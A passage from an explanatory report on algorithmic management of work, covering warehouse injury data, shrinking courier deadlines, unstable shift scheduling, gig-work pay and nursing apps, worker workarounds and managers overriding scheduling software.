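Amazon warehouses with and without robots offer a better comparison, because the company is the same but the pace differs. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, studied injury records from 141 Amazon fulfillment centers between 2016 and 2020. Injuries severe enough to cause missed work were 40% less common at centers with robots, but less severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, were 77% more common.

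Whether robots raise the total number of injuries depends on what share of them are severe. Suppose a traditional warehouse has 100 injuries, 40 of them severe. With robots, severe injuries would fall from 40 to 24 and the others would rise from 60 to 106, for a total of 130. The total would fall only if about two-thirds or more of the original injuries were severe.

Different definitions of a serious injury also explain an apparent contradiction with earlier figures. OnLabor cites a union analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center in which Amazon's robotic sites had a serious injury rate 54% higher than its other sites in 2019. The Center counts light-duty cases as serious, whereas Burtch and colleagues class them as non-severe.

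Burtch and colleagues find that the faster pace accounts for at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that the increase was sharpest around Prime Day and the winter holidays. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by workers. People at robotic sites found the job less exhausting, but some reported picking targets two to three times those at traditional sites.

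Robots also make the work more repetitive, and repeating one movement all day may injure someone even at a moderate speed. The study therefore supports pace as one cause of injury without giving its exact share. VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians*, by contrast, reports that industrial robots have made Chinese workplaces markedly safer, as one would expect where robots take over dangerous tasks without feeding work to people faster.

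Martín, Jelenko and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 publications on warehouses, delivery apps and other workplaces in *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation*. They associate algorithmic management with heavier workloads, time pressure, stress and burnout, most of which would never appear in an injury log.

### Shrinking delivery times in China and India

A delivery app predicts how long the restaurant will need, how long the ride will take and how long the courier will spend finding the customer's door. The total becomes the delivery time promised to the customer and often the courier's deadline. If a courier runs a red light to meet that deadline, the app records a short trip, and a model trained on that record will predict shorter trips.

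The Chinese magazine Renwu brought this problem to public attention in September 2020 with an investigation of couriers for the country's two largest food delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. A former manager of a Meituan delivery station recalled that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometer delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Couriers described speeding and riding against traffic to keep up.

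The ratchet may not explain all of the reduction in delivery times. Better routing and more couriers per district also shorten deliveries, and competition gives platforms a reason to promise faster delivery. To measure the ratchet's effect alone, a researcher would need to know how much of the saved time came from couriers breaking traffic rules, which the platforms do not publish.

Both companies responded within days. Ele.me offered customers a button to give the courier an extra five or ten minutes, which left the deadline unchanged. Meituan promised couriers eight minutes of flexibility. In 2021, Chinese regulators told platforms not to use the strictest result of their algorithms as the standard for couriers, and Meituan explained that it calculates one predicted time and three protective minimums, then uses the longest of the four. A minimum like this can stop deadlines from shrinking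 as couriers speed up, but only if the platform does not recalculate it from recent fast trips.

Meituan later pledged to replace pay deductions for late orders with a points system by the end of 2025. This weakens the link between a missed deadline and the courier's income, though how much depends on what the points are worth. Couriers would still lose income for late deliveries if a low score meant fewer orders.

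In India, the dispute is over a fixed delivery time of about ten minutes, which Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy's Instamart advertised for groceries from small local warehouses. Unions of delivery workers called strikes on December 25 and 31, 2025, with demands that included an end to the ten-minute model. In January 2026, Blinkit removed the ten-minute claim from its advertising after the labor minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, pressed the companies to drop the deadline.

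Deepinder Goyal, who then ran Blinkit's parent company, Eternal, had argued that the speed comes from having stores nearby and that the app shows couriers no countdown. The arithmetic partly supports this. If packing takes two and a half minutes and the customer lives two kilometers away, the courier needs to average only 16 kilometers an hour. At four kilometers, the courier must average 32, including time spent at traffic lights and on stairs, which is hard to do safely in a crowded city.

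Removing the slogan may make customers less impatient, but it doesn't change the distance or the pay. A courier who earns a fee per order, or a bonus for completing a set number in a day, still has a reason to hurry when no clock is visible.

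## Short notice, waiting and other unpaid time

A courier paid per order earns nothing between orders, and a shop worker whose manager sends them home at 15:00 earns nothing for the rest of the afternoon. Both have kept time free for work that did not come. On the hospital ward in the earlier example, the employer paid a sixteenth nurse to provide slack. Shops and delivery apps also need slack, because no forecast is exact, but they can often leave workers to provide it unpaid.

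### How a wrong forecast becomes a worker's problem

Suppose a shop needs one hour of staff time for every ten customers. It expects 400 customers on Saturday, so it schedules 40 hours at €14 each. By early afternoon it is clear that only 300 will come, which makes ten of those hours unnecessary. If everyone stays, the shop pays €140 for idle time. If the software flags the shortfall and the manager sends people home, the staff lose that €140 in wages instead.

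Staff lose more in total than the shop saves. They may have to pay a babysitter the same for half a shift, and few other employers will hire someone for the afternoon at an hour's notice. If 500 customers come instead, the manager asks people to stay late. They earn more that day but have to give up their plans.

An employer that can cancel hours for free has a reason to schedule enough workers for the busiest possible Saturday and then send home anyone it doesn't need. It also gains less from a better forecast. On-call shifts are the most extreme example, since the worker must keep the time free but generally earns nothing unless the manager calls. Fair-workweek laws in some American cities make employers pay for late changes.

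Customers cause only some of these changes. In *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018) found that week-to-week changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours at the Gap clothing stores they studied. Store managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which changed deliveries and promotions after they had published the schedule. One manager expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another used 70 hours of staff time to prepare for a visit by executives who never came.

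The interviews do not show how much of the variation came from headquarters. Gap also set each store's hours from a sales forecast, so poor forecasts may have caused some of the unexplained variation. But even an accurate model of shoppers' behavior could not have predicted the missing boxes.

### The Gap experiment

Between November 2015 and August 2016, the same researchers tested steadier schedules in 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago. Nine stores carried on as before. The other 19 introduced five changes:

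- an app through which staff could swap shifts without a manager
- standard start and end times for shifts
- more regular days and times for each person
- a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week for a core group of part-timers
- extra staff in 13 of the stores, at times when the data suggested they would raise sales

Gap's software went on producing schedules as before, and managers in the 19 stores often overrode them.

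*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert, Williams and Pendem, 2022) reports that sales rose by 3.3% and labor fell by 1.8%, so productivity rose by 5.1%. These figures come from comparing all the stores assigned to each group, whether or not their managers carried out every change. The 2018 report gave the increase in median sales as 7%.

Schedules became only slightly steadier. Williams and colleagues measured instability as the standard deviation of a person's weekly hours divided by their average weekly hours, which came to 0.71 across the staff. For someone who averages 20 hours a week, that is a standard deviation of about 14.2 hours. The changes reduced instability by 4% for employees with average seniority, which would lower the standard deviation in this example to about 13.6 hours. A worker would hardly notice that difference, so the gain in productivity is surprising.

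One explanation is that the changes affected who was working. Fewer of the experienced employees left the 19 stores, although overall turnover did not change. Kesavan said managers picked more experienced people when they had to improve stability, according to HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds*. If that is the reason, a chain where everyone is new might gain less.

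The gain did not bring employees longer hours. In the second quarter of 2016, when the changes were strongest, hourly staff worked an average of 18.3 hours a week in the 19 stores and 19.9 hours in the others. About half of the part-timers in both groups wanted more hours. The core group's hours rose from 21 a week to 26, but the group had only 77 members.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers randomly assigned only 25 of the stores, because three that had helped to develop the changes stayed in the treatment group. The experiment tested all five changes together, so nobody can say which of them mattered. Gap had already introduced two weeks' notice and abolished on-call shifts in all its American stores, so the results do not show the effect of either policy.

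After the study, Gap shortened its notice period from two weeks to ten days and told The New York Times that it had not committed to changes like those in the experiment. Williams and colleagues argue that unstable schedules look cheap to headquarters because nobody there records their costs. For example, one manager spent three to four hours writing a weekly schedule before the experiment's changes and an hour and a half afterwards, but retailers rarely track that time.

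### How much notice is enough

Evidence from restaurants suggests that a schedule change during a shift hurts sales more than one made two days ahead. In *Call to Duty*, Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou (2021) analyzed 1.4 million transactions at 25 restaurants of an American chain. Servers who learned of a shift about two days beforehand sold as much as usual, but when managers changed servers' hours on the day, sales per server were 4.4% lower.

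Most of these same-day changes meant staying longer, according to INFORMS's *New Research Shows Unpredictable Work Schedules Impact Restaurant Revenue* (2021). The researchers adjusted for tiredness and suggest that the effect arose because servers made less effort to sell extra dishes and drinks. It was larger among less skilled servers and outside the rush hours.

In a model of the restaurants' staffing, scheduling more servers in advance raised expected profit by up to 1%, but no restaurant tested this. The study also measures only the employer's loss, and two days' notice may be enough to protect sales but too short for servers to find childcare.

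The largest surveys of the workers come from the Shift Project, which recruits employees of big American retail and restaurant chains through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (Schneider and Harknett, 2018) uses its data to compare people with more and less stable schedules. The Shift Project reports that, of the 27,792 workers in the sample, about two-thirds had less than two weeks' notice of their schedule and a third less than one week. Employers had canceled a shift for 14% of the sample in the previous month.

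| Outcome, after statistical adjustment | Shift canceled | No shift canceled |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological distress | 64% | Under 50% |
| Fair or poor sleep | 82% | 72% |
| Not too happy | 43% | 26% |

After adjusting for wages, household income, weekly hours and other factors, Schneider and Harknett found that unstable schedules were more strongly linked to distress, poor sleep and unhappiness than hourly wages were. Conflict between work and the rest of life accounted for more of that link than money worries did.

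*Losing sleep over work scheduling?* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020) used a later sample of more than 16,000 workers and found that most kinds of unstable schedule were more strongly linked to poor sleep than regular night work or having a preschool child. The healthy-worker effect may make regular night work look less harmful than it is, so this does not mean that a canceled shift is worse for the body than a night shift.

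The surveys cannot rule out other causes. A chain that cancels shifts may also have harsh managers, and unhappy workers may be more likely to remember a cancellation. *Association between unpredictable work schedule changes and sleep disorders among wage workers* (2026) points out that most of the wider health evidence is about shift work or long hours rather than unpredictability itself. Two studies come closer to showing cause and effect. *Unstable hours, unequal health* (2026) follows American workers over short periods, including those who cut their hours or stop working because of their health, and also suggests that unstable hours are a health risk. Harknett and colleagues report that sleep improved by 6% to 8% in the Gap experiment, though only about half of the staff answered its surveys.

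### The interpreters' account

In 2025, interpreters at LanguageLine Solutions, an American company that provides phone and video interpreting, began to find unpaid gaps in their previously regular working weeks. Huo (2026) collected their testimony in *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay*, a report for NPR.

Yves Valerus, who interprets between Haitian Creole and English, said she could have a normal schedule on Thursday morning and learn by the end of the shift that she had no work on Friday. Sometimes she came back from lunch to find that her day was over. Karolina Yermak, a Russian interpreter, described a day with seven hours off and then an hour and a half of work in the evening. Valerus's tax forms, which NPR saw, show that her income from the company fell by 18% between 2024 and 2025.

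Interpreters also said that the one or two minutes they used to have between calls had been cut to a mandatory 15 seconds. Those minutes had been paid. If their account is right, the company removed slack from the working day while interpreters gained unpaid free hours that they could not easily use. The code of conduct barred them from working for other translation services during those hours.

LanguageLine confirms part of this. It says schedules have been less predictable than normal, that it uses NiCE software to forecast calls and set schedules, and that it is adjusting the system to give staff more stability. It attributes the cuts to low demand across the industry, caused partly by new government policies.

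The downturn and the new software came at about the same time, so the fall in Valerus's pay does not show what the software did. Lower demand alone could explain the lost hours. The scattered hours are stronger evidence of the software's effect, since workers say earlier cuts had not broken up their days in this way. Checking this would require comparing the schedules with the number of calls, and only the company has both.

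### What an hour of gig work pays

In an example with assumed figures, a ride-hail driver keeps the app open for ten hours, spending six with passengers, one driving to pick them up and three waiting. The platform pays $30 for each hour with a passenger, or $180 for the day.

| Time and costs counted | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|
| The 6 hours with passengers | $30.00 |
| Also the hour driving to them | $25.71 |
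| Also the 3 hours of waiting | $18.00 |
| All 10 hours, after $40 for fuel and wear | $14.00 |

If 100 such drivers are online, about 60 have passengers, 10 are on their way to pick one up and 30 are free. If 20 more log on and the number of passengers stays the same, 50 drivers are free instead of 30, so the nearest one is usually closer and passengers wait less. But each driver now spends only half their time with passengers, and earnings before costs fall from $18 an hour to $15.

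The platform pays nothing for the 20 extra drivers. If it had to pay $15 for each hour of waiting, it would have to decide whether faster pickups were worth an extra $300 an hour. In practice, faster pickups may attract more passengers, and some drivers will leave when earnings fall. Both effects limit the decline in earnings, but the platform still doesn't pay for the waiting.

The burden of waiting depends on where a driver waits. A driver at home can cook dinner with the app open, but one in an airport parking lot can do almost nothing else.

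### Bonuses and workers' suspicions in India

Platforms often use bonuses to keep enough people online. A courier might get an extra ₹150 for completing 20 orders in a day. After 19 orders, an hour without work costs the courier the bonus as well as the fee.

For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in India and 21 other people, including platform executives and worker advocates. From the second group of interviews, they report a claim that orders slow down just as a worker nears a bonus threshold, and that workers see this as deliberate. The claim reflects what workers perceive, and Kumar and Narayanan had no platform data to test it.

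The slowdown could be real without being deliberate. Food orders fall after the dinner rush, and a courier who started at midday may reach the nineteenth order at about that time. A slow hour just before a bonus is also easier to remember than a slow hour in the morning. A platform could settle the question by comparing waiting times for couriers who are one order short of a bonus and couriers in the same area at the same moment who are far from one. If the first group waits longer, the time of day cannot be the reason.

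Some workers also thought the app gave more orders and better pay to people who stayed online longer. That belief gives them a reason to keep waiting, whether or not it is true.

### Why an hour limit can fail

Some Indian platforms log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue, according to one of the people Kumar and Narayanan interviewed. This protects a driver who uses only one app. But if two companies each set a ten-hour limit, a driver can work ten hours on one app and then five on the other. As with a nurse's second job, neither company has a record of the other hours, so neither limit prevents the driver from working fifteen hours.

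Adding up the companies' totals would not solve this, because drivers can keep two apps open while they wait, so eight hours at the wheel could appear as 16. The companies would need to combine the start and end times of each session, which competitors have little reason to share. Kumar and Narayanan report that some platforms look at activity on workers' phones to see which other gig apps they use. That information could help enforce a joint limit, but workers may reasonably object to the surveillance.

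Banning second apps would also cost drivers money. If the driver in the earlier example spends one of the three waiting hours carrying another app's passengers at the same rate, earnings rise from $18 to $21 an hour before costs. Long days are already common in India. Kumar and Narayanan cite a survey by the organization Janpahal in which 85% of gig workers said they worked more than eight hours a day.

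### Nursing shifts through an app

Several American companies now offer nursing shifts in much the same way. *Uber for Nursing* (Wells and Ustek Spilda, 2024) is a brief for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, based on interviews with 29 nurses and nursing assistants who had used ShiftKey, ShiftMed, Clipboard Health or CareRev. It describes workers who pay fees to bid for shifts and win them by offering to work for less than others. They receive no pay for the time they spend searching and bidding.

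Canceling a shift lowers a worker's rating, even when the reason is illness, and a low rating can mean fewer shifts or a ban. One nursing assistant with COVID-19 went to work at a hospital because she could not work out how to cancel without hurting her rating. A hospital that gives its own staff sick pay bears part of the cost of an absence. Without sick pay, workers bear that cost themselves or come in sick and put patients at risk.

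According to the brief, most facilities don't require orientation for gig workers, who may not know where the supplies are or whom to call in an emergency. *Gig Work Is Invading Nursing Homes. The Risks Can Be Deadly* (Bansal, 2026), an investigation by Proof News and WIRED, describes a 2022 case in which a nurse on a ShiftKey shift, who had received no orientation on the home's procedures, gave a 93-year-old resident insulin meant for her roommate. The resident died twelve days later.

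ShiftKey's chief executive, Mike Vitek, told the journalists that each facility is responsible for its own training, and that ShiftKey checks workers' credentials and backgrounds but does not employ them. He disputed that the model harms the industry, saying it lets experienced nurses choose their schedules and helps facilities fill gaps. He confirmed that a formula gives each worker a reliability score, which nurses said affects their chances of getting shifts. But he said a person reviews any concern about a worker.

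Neither source shows how often gig nurses make mistakes compared with permanent staff or traditional agency nurses. Inspection reports record problems but not the number of shifts that went well, and 29 interviews cannot represent the more than 200,000 workers ShiftKey says it has. But Vitek's answer explains how a nurse can end up without an orientation. An hour of training costs a nursing home the same whether the nurse stays for a year or for one shift, so a home that fills its gaps with nurses who may not return has the least reason to pay for it.

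The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published a follow-up on five platforms, *Uber for Nursing* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), it criticizes the platforms' use of algorithms to set the pay for each shift. *Nurses Sound Alarm as 'Uber for Nursing' Apps Push to Deregulate Healthcare* adds that two nurses can receive different rates for the same shift. Hospitals have also tried bidding systems for their own employees. *The Gig Is Up* (Still, 2026) reports that UNC Health in North Carolina dropped the software BidShift after its plan to make nurses compete for extra shifts caused an outcry on social media.

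### What flexibility is worth

Many people choose app work because they want control over their hours. Wells and Ustek Spilda say this attracts nurses to the apps, especially since the pandemic. An electrician told Kumar and Narayanan that he had been unemployed before joining a platform and could now support his family and pay off his debts. But for many of the Indian workers, gig work was one of few options rather than a first choice.

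Schneider and Harknett cite an experiment by Mas and Pallais in which workers would accept 20% lower wages to avoid short notice of their schedules. For the shop worker on €14 an hour, that would mean earning €11.20. They also cite a Federal Reserve survey in which half of workers preferred a stable job to a variable one that paid "somewhat more", and 40% still preferred it when the variable job paid "a lot more". Many people would therefore accept variable hours for enough money.

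These figures do not measure the value of logging on and off at will, which a driver may enjoy even when the day's earnings are unpredictable. Workers can also sometimes have both control and a steady schedule. In the Gap stores with steadier schedules, 62% of part-timers used the app to offer or pick up a shift, and 75% of staff who answered the survey said they had a say in which days they worked, compared with 66% in the other stores. But the app was less useful at short notice. Colleagues took 72% of the shifts posted at least a week ahead and only 30% of those posted within 24 hours of the start.

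The freedom to log off is most useful to people who can afford to use it. A driver with a salary from another job can go home on a slow evening. A driver who needs $700 a week before costs must stay online for about 39 hours at $18 an hour, or about 47 hours if more drivers join and earnings fall to $15 an hour.

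## How workers repair bad plans and why the software does not learn

Home-care workers visit older people to help them wash, dress and eat. In an invented example, an agency's software allows 30 minutes for one client's morning visit, but the client has grown frailer and now needs 40. The worker's phone records only when each visit starts.

| | Plan | What happens | What the phone records |
|---|---|---|---|
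| First visit | 09:00 to 09:30 | 09:00 to 09:40 | Start at 09:00 |
| Break | 09:30 to 09:45 | 09:40 to 09:45 | Nothing |
| Drive | 09:45 to 10:00 | 09:45 to 10:00 | Nothing |
| Second visit | From 10:00 | From 10:00 | Start at 10:00 |

The client received proper care, but the worker lost two-thirds of a break. Both visits started on time, so nobody at the agency has reason to think 30 minutes is too short, and the software will allow 30 minutes again tomorrow. Giving up the break is a workaround, an unplanned action by which a worker makes an unworkable plan succeed, or appear to succeed.

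Without a break at that point, the ten minutes would have to come from the drive, the second client's visit or the worker's free time at the end of the day. The agency would notice a problem only if the second visit started late, and might then blame the worker.

Recording when each visit ends would help only if the recorded times were accurate. Suppose the worker has to explain every overrun to a manager. On four mornings out of five, the worker taps "finished" when the allotted time runs out and then carries on. The software regularly resets the allowance to the average recorded time. If $d_n$ is the current allowance in minutes and $r$ is the share of overruns that the worker records, the next allowance is

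$$d_{n+1} = d_n + r(40 - d_n)$$

With $r = 0.2$, the allowance rises from 30 minutes to 32, then 33.6, and reaches only 36.7 after five updates. If the worker never records an overrun, $r$ is 0 and the allowance stays at 30 no matter how often the software updates it. Any rule that makes overruns awkward to report lowers $r$.

A bad plan can also persist because a company knows about its flaws and accepts them. The Batch, an AI newsletter, summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on Amazon Flex, a program in which drivers deliver parcels in their own cars. Former drivers said the program did not account for long lines at distribution centers, gated apartment complexes or bad weather. A former Amazon manager told Bloomberg that the company knew its system had flaws but decided that the efficiency gain was worth the risk of bad publicity.

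### Repairs, dangerous shortcuts and gaming

The care worker could have dealt with the missing ten minutes in other ways, and the agency might not have been able to tell them apart.

| What the worker does | Type of workaround | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up most of the break | A repair that serves the task | The worker |
| Drives too fast to the next client | A shortcut that adds danger | The worker and other road users |
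| Taps "finished" at 09:30 and stays until 09:40 | Gaming that protects the worker from a metric | The worker, and later anyone who gets the same 30 minutes |

Repairs can be unpleasant even when they endanger nobody else. Brown (2021), an Amazon warehouse worker, told the US Senate Finance Committee that workers often had to run to the bathroom and back in under two minutes to stay out of trouble. This is one person's account, but it fits the warehouse targets described earlier, which workers can meet by skipping pauses.

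*Amazon delivery drivers were told to turn off safety apps*, from The Verge Today, summarizes a Vice report on the independent companies that employ many of Amazon's delivery drivers. Some drivers said their managers or dispatchers asked them to switch off Mentor, an app that monitors how safely they drive, so they could go faster and finish their routes. They were told to leave it on just long enough to earn a good score. If that happened, the routes would have looked feasible and the driving safe in the data. By these accounts, the instruction came from managers or dispatchers, so it would be unfair to blame this dangerous shortcut on reckless drivers.

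Gaming the system can also correct a faulty measurement. In Cheon and Erickson's study, trainers look idle unless a code is entered by hand. A trainer might scan a few items between explanations to avoid being recorded as idle. The system would then correctly show that the trainer is working, but it would show the wrong task. The employer still gets worse data, because the hour spent training now looks like an hour of slow picking.

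### Nurses who fix problems and tell nobody

The best-known research on unreported repairs comes from hospitals. Tucker and Edmondson's *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003) draws on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The nurses kept running into missing supplies, faulty equipment and information that had not arrived. They nearly always fixed the immediate problem so that work could continue, which the paper calls first-order problem solving. They seldom went on to tell someone who could remove the cause, which it calls second-order problem solving.

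A nurse who runs out of clean linen, for example, can take some from the ward next door. The patient gets a clean bed, but the ward next door is now short of linen. The laundry hears no complaint, so it delivers the same amount the next day. Reporting the problem would take time away from patients, and hospitals tend to admire nurses who cope without asking for help.

Tucker and Edmondson studied supplies and equipment rather than rosters, long before hospitals had AI scheduling tools, so software did not create the habit of fixing problems without reporting them. But a manager who walks the ward may still see a nurse carrying linen down the corridor, while a scheduling program cannot detect a repair that is missing from its data.

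Missed breaks are the closest equivalent in scheduling. In the American study *The Effects of Work Breaks on Staff Nurse Performance* (2004), Rogers, Hwang and Scott asked 393 hospital nurses to keep logbooks and found that they had a break free of patient care on fewer than half of their shifts. Payroll rules determine whether a planner can take account of missed breaks. If a hospital automatically deducts 30 minutes for a meal, a nurse who works through it has to file a claim. Otherwise, the data will show that the nurse took the break and the shift was correctly staffed. Some BART employees receive overtime pay for missed breaks, which gives their employer a cost it can count.

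Informal swaps can also leave the program with wrong or incomplete information. Suppose a nurse with a sick child gives Wednesday's early shift to a colleague who is working late on Tuesday. The ward has full cover, but the colleague now has little time to rest between the two shifts. If nobody updates the roster, the program checks the wrong person's rest period. If the nurses do update it, the program still has no record of why they swapped, and next month it may give the parent another shift they cannot work.

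Worked hours can differ a lot from planned ones. A researcher who judged the Norwegian trial by its planned rosters would have missed the quick returns that came from absences and last-minute changes.

### Buses that leave on time

Recovery time is the slack between a bus driver's trips, when the driver can also rest or use a toilet. Suppose a timetable allows 50 minutes for a trip and eight minutes of recovery, but traffic has slowed and the trip now takes 56 minutes. A driver who waits only two minutes can start the next trip on time. After six such trips, the driver has had 12 minutes of rest instead of 48, and every bus has left on schedule.

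If the driver insisted on the full eight minutes each time, the delays would add up, and the sixth trip would finish 36 minutes late. Passengers would complain, and the agency would have a reason to change the timetable. By taking less time, the driver spares passengers the delay but also removes the agency's reason to correct the timetable.

This information is easier to reconstruct for buses than for home care, because many buses transmit their position. An agency can calculate how much recovery time each driver had by comparing arrivals with the timetable, but not if it measures only whether buses leave on time.

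Unite's survey of drivers in London provides indirect evidence that they lose this recovery time. Many respondents blamed tight timetables for late finishes, and delays that make a driver finish late have often used up the recovery time first. However, the survey counted late finishes but not skipped rest.

### What happened when an algorithm expected packers to disagree

Workers' departures from a plan are much easier to learn from when the employer records both the instruction and what the worker did. Alibaba had such data for its packing stations, where workers receive instructions from an algorithm on which box to use for an order and in what sequence to pack the items. The algorithm is designed to minimize empty space in the box.

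Sun and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that workers departed from the algorithm's instructions on which box to use for 5.8% of packages. About three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, according to Imdahl's slides summarizing the study, and packing took about 50% longer when workers switched.

The researchers distinguish two reasons for switching. In an information deviation, the worker has information the algorithm lacks and uses it to find a better solution. A packer might notice that a winter coat will squash into a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly. Ten oddly shaped items may fit into a small box in only one arrangement, and a packer who can't find it will start again with a bigger box.

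Sun and colleagues then used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box. For those packages, a new algorithm changed the instruction in advance, typically by prescribing a larger box. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one.

| Packages with a high predicted chance of switching | Original algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
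| Workers switched to a larger box | 29.5% | 23.8% |
| Average packing time | Baseline | 4.5% lower |

Fewer switches probably explain only part of the time saved. If a switch really adds 50% to packing time, cutting the switch rate by 5.7 percentage points would shorten the average by about 2.5%. The rest may come from workers who would have followed the original instruction anyway but packed faster with the roomier box.

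The new algorithm uses more cardboard, but it saves more in labor than the extra cardboard costs. Olin Blog's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* reports that Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year.

The experiment is strong evidence that designers can improve a plan by treating workers' departures from it as information about the plan. Workers still packed nearly a quarter of the targeted packages in a larger box than the algorithm had chosen, so the algorithm only partly predicted their choices. The researchers measured packing time but not strain. If Alibaba raised its hourly targets to match the faster packing, the ratchet effect would leave workers with little benefit from the easier boxes.

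### Managers who change the schedule

An override is a recorded change that a manager or worker makes to the software's plan. Overrides may be very common. In *AI Powered Analytics*, Indeavor, which sells scheduling software, cites a Harvard study of 99 million shifts and says that managers overrode the AI-generated schedule for 84% of them. Indeavor blames poor data, which its product is meant to fix. The figure alone does not show how large the changes were or whether they improved the schedules.

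Several studies suggest that it can help when managers change the software's schedules. In a chapter of Kwon's *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), Kwon, Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo study how store managers can raise labor productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. In another chapter, Kwon and Raman argue that inconsistent schedules may match staff to demand more closely but can also make employees late or absent more often. A manager who evens out an employee's hours may therefore prevent absences that the tool does not connect with its schedules. Managers in the Gap experiment also overrode their software to make schedules steadier, and sales rose.

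Frontline workers can improve on a rule too. SMU's *Human Decision-Making is a Rich Source of Business Analytics* (2017) describes research on restaurants where staff were supposed to follow a rule for assigning new customers to waiters. They often used their own judgment instead, which improved both performance and profit. A host can see, for example, that one waiter is struggling with a difficult table.

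Research on stock and sales forecasts shows more clearly when overrides work. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a spare parts chain, where profits were 4.92% higher on average when merchants could adjust the forecasts that fed the inventory algorithm. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of 39 recent papers, the merchants helped most with high-margin products, products with little sales history and products from large suppliers. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern at another large retailer. Managers improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but did harm when under pressure from others or given the wrong incentives.

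The merchants changed the forecast and let the algorithm work out the order. In scheduling, the same approach keeps the roster within its hard constraints. If a ward manager expects 30 patients instead of 24 and corrects the forecast, the solver draws up a new roster that still obeys them all. A manager who edits the finished roster by hand can easily create a quick return without noticing.

Overrides also go wrong because people misjudge the value of what they know. In three experiments in the special issue, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict demand with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. Suppose the software forecasts 24 patients, and a manager who expects 30 settles on 27. That is too low if the manager has heard that a nearby hospital is closing its emergency department,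 but if the manager has only a bad feeling, 24 is probably the better figure. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced this error, because they could then judge whether they knew anything those inputs left out.

IESE, a business school, reports that pricing managers at the fashion chain Zara were more likely to depart from a tool's recommendations when they had too many to check. An override by an overloaded manager may therefore contain no information about the plan. Clear feedback on how much revenue their decisions had brought in led the managers with the most overrides to follow the tool more.

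### Amazon's hidden hours

In July 2026, Business Insider reported on a dispute over staffing software that Amazon is testing in a few American warehouses. One tool rechecks staffing every few minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), internal documents project savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year.

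Managers kept overriding the software or asking engineers to turn it off. Some said it reacted to brief dips in package numbers or took people away from urgent work. One asked whether it understood that a tall, 250-pound man was much better at a physical task than a 67-year-old woman weighing under 100 pounds. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds that many managers feared understaffing would hurt their own area's productivity.

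Some of these changes were not recorded as overrides. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, Amazon's documents describe overstaffing at some sites and managers who edited time records to hide hours. Amazon concluded that it could not measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers followed it, and in one planning document it named "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026. Amazon disputes the report's premise. It says that managers still make the final decisions, that the messages came from a few managers in a feedback channel, and that the documents are from an early stage.

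Amazon has a point about measurement. Suppose the software recommends ten people for an area, and the manager keeps twelve and hides the extra hours. If the area meets its target, ten people will appear to have been enough, and the software may recommend nine the next month.

But making managers follow the software's staffing recommendation would not necessarily fix the data. If only ten people are there, they may meet the target by skipping breaks. That workaround would replace the manager's, and the data would again make ten look like enough. To find out whether it is, Amazon would also have to record missed breaks, injuries and how often people ask to leave the area. It could then enforce the recommendation on randomly chosen shifts and compare the results with shifts where managers decide the staffing.

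### Should the software copy what people do?

Some departures from the plan are mistakes, and others serve the person who makes them. A manager may give friends the best shifts, or keep two spare workers to make their own area look good while another falls behind. The special issue cites several earlier studies in which people's reluctance to follow algorithms made results worse. Software that copied every override would repeat these habits at every site.

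Ignoring overrides would be equally careless, because even a selfish change can reveal a real problem. A manager who keeps two spare workers to protect a productivity score may also be giving everyone in the area time to drink water. To judge the change, the employer has to compare output, neighboring areas and the effects on workers across similar shifts with and without it. If the employer counts only labor cost, every override that adds staff will look like an error.

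Alibaba's algorithm predicted where packers would depart from their instructions, and it changed an instruction where a larger box was likely to save time. It did not assume that packers were always right, but the effect of a departure mattered more than the reason for it. An instruction that packers often cannot carry out is a poor one, even if they fail because they miss the only arrangement that fits, which is a mistake by the algorithm's standard.

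Scheduling software could also predict workarounds in order to rely on them. If it learned from phone data how often the care worker skipped a break to arrive on time, it might add ten minutes to every frail client's visit. But if its objective function counted only labor cost and late arrivals, it would leave the visit at 30 minutes and give the tightest rounds to the workers most willing to skip breaks.

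## What AI agents do when they manage people

The care worker's software kept allowing 30 minutes for a 40-minute visit because it had no record that the visit ran over. An AI agent could message the worker to ask about the visit. If the worker replied that the client could no longer stand up alone, the agent could lengthen the visit and warn the next client of the delay.

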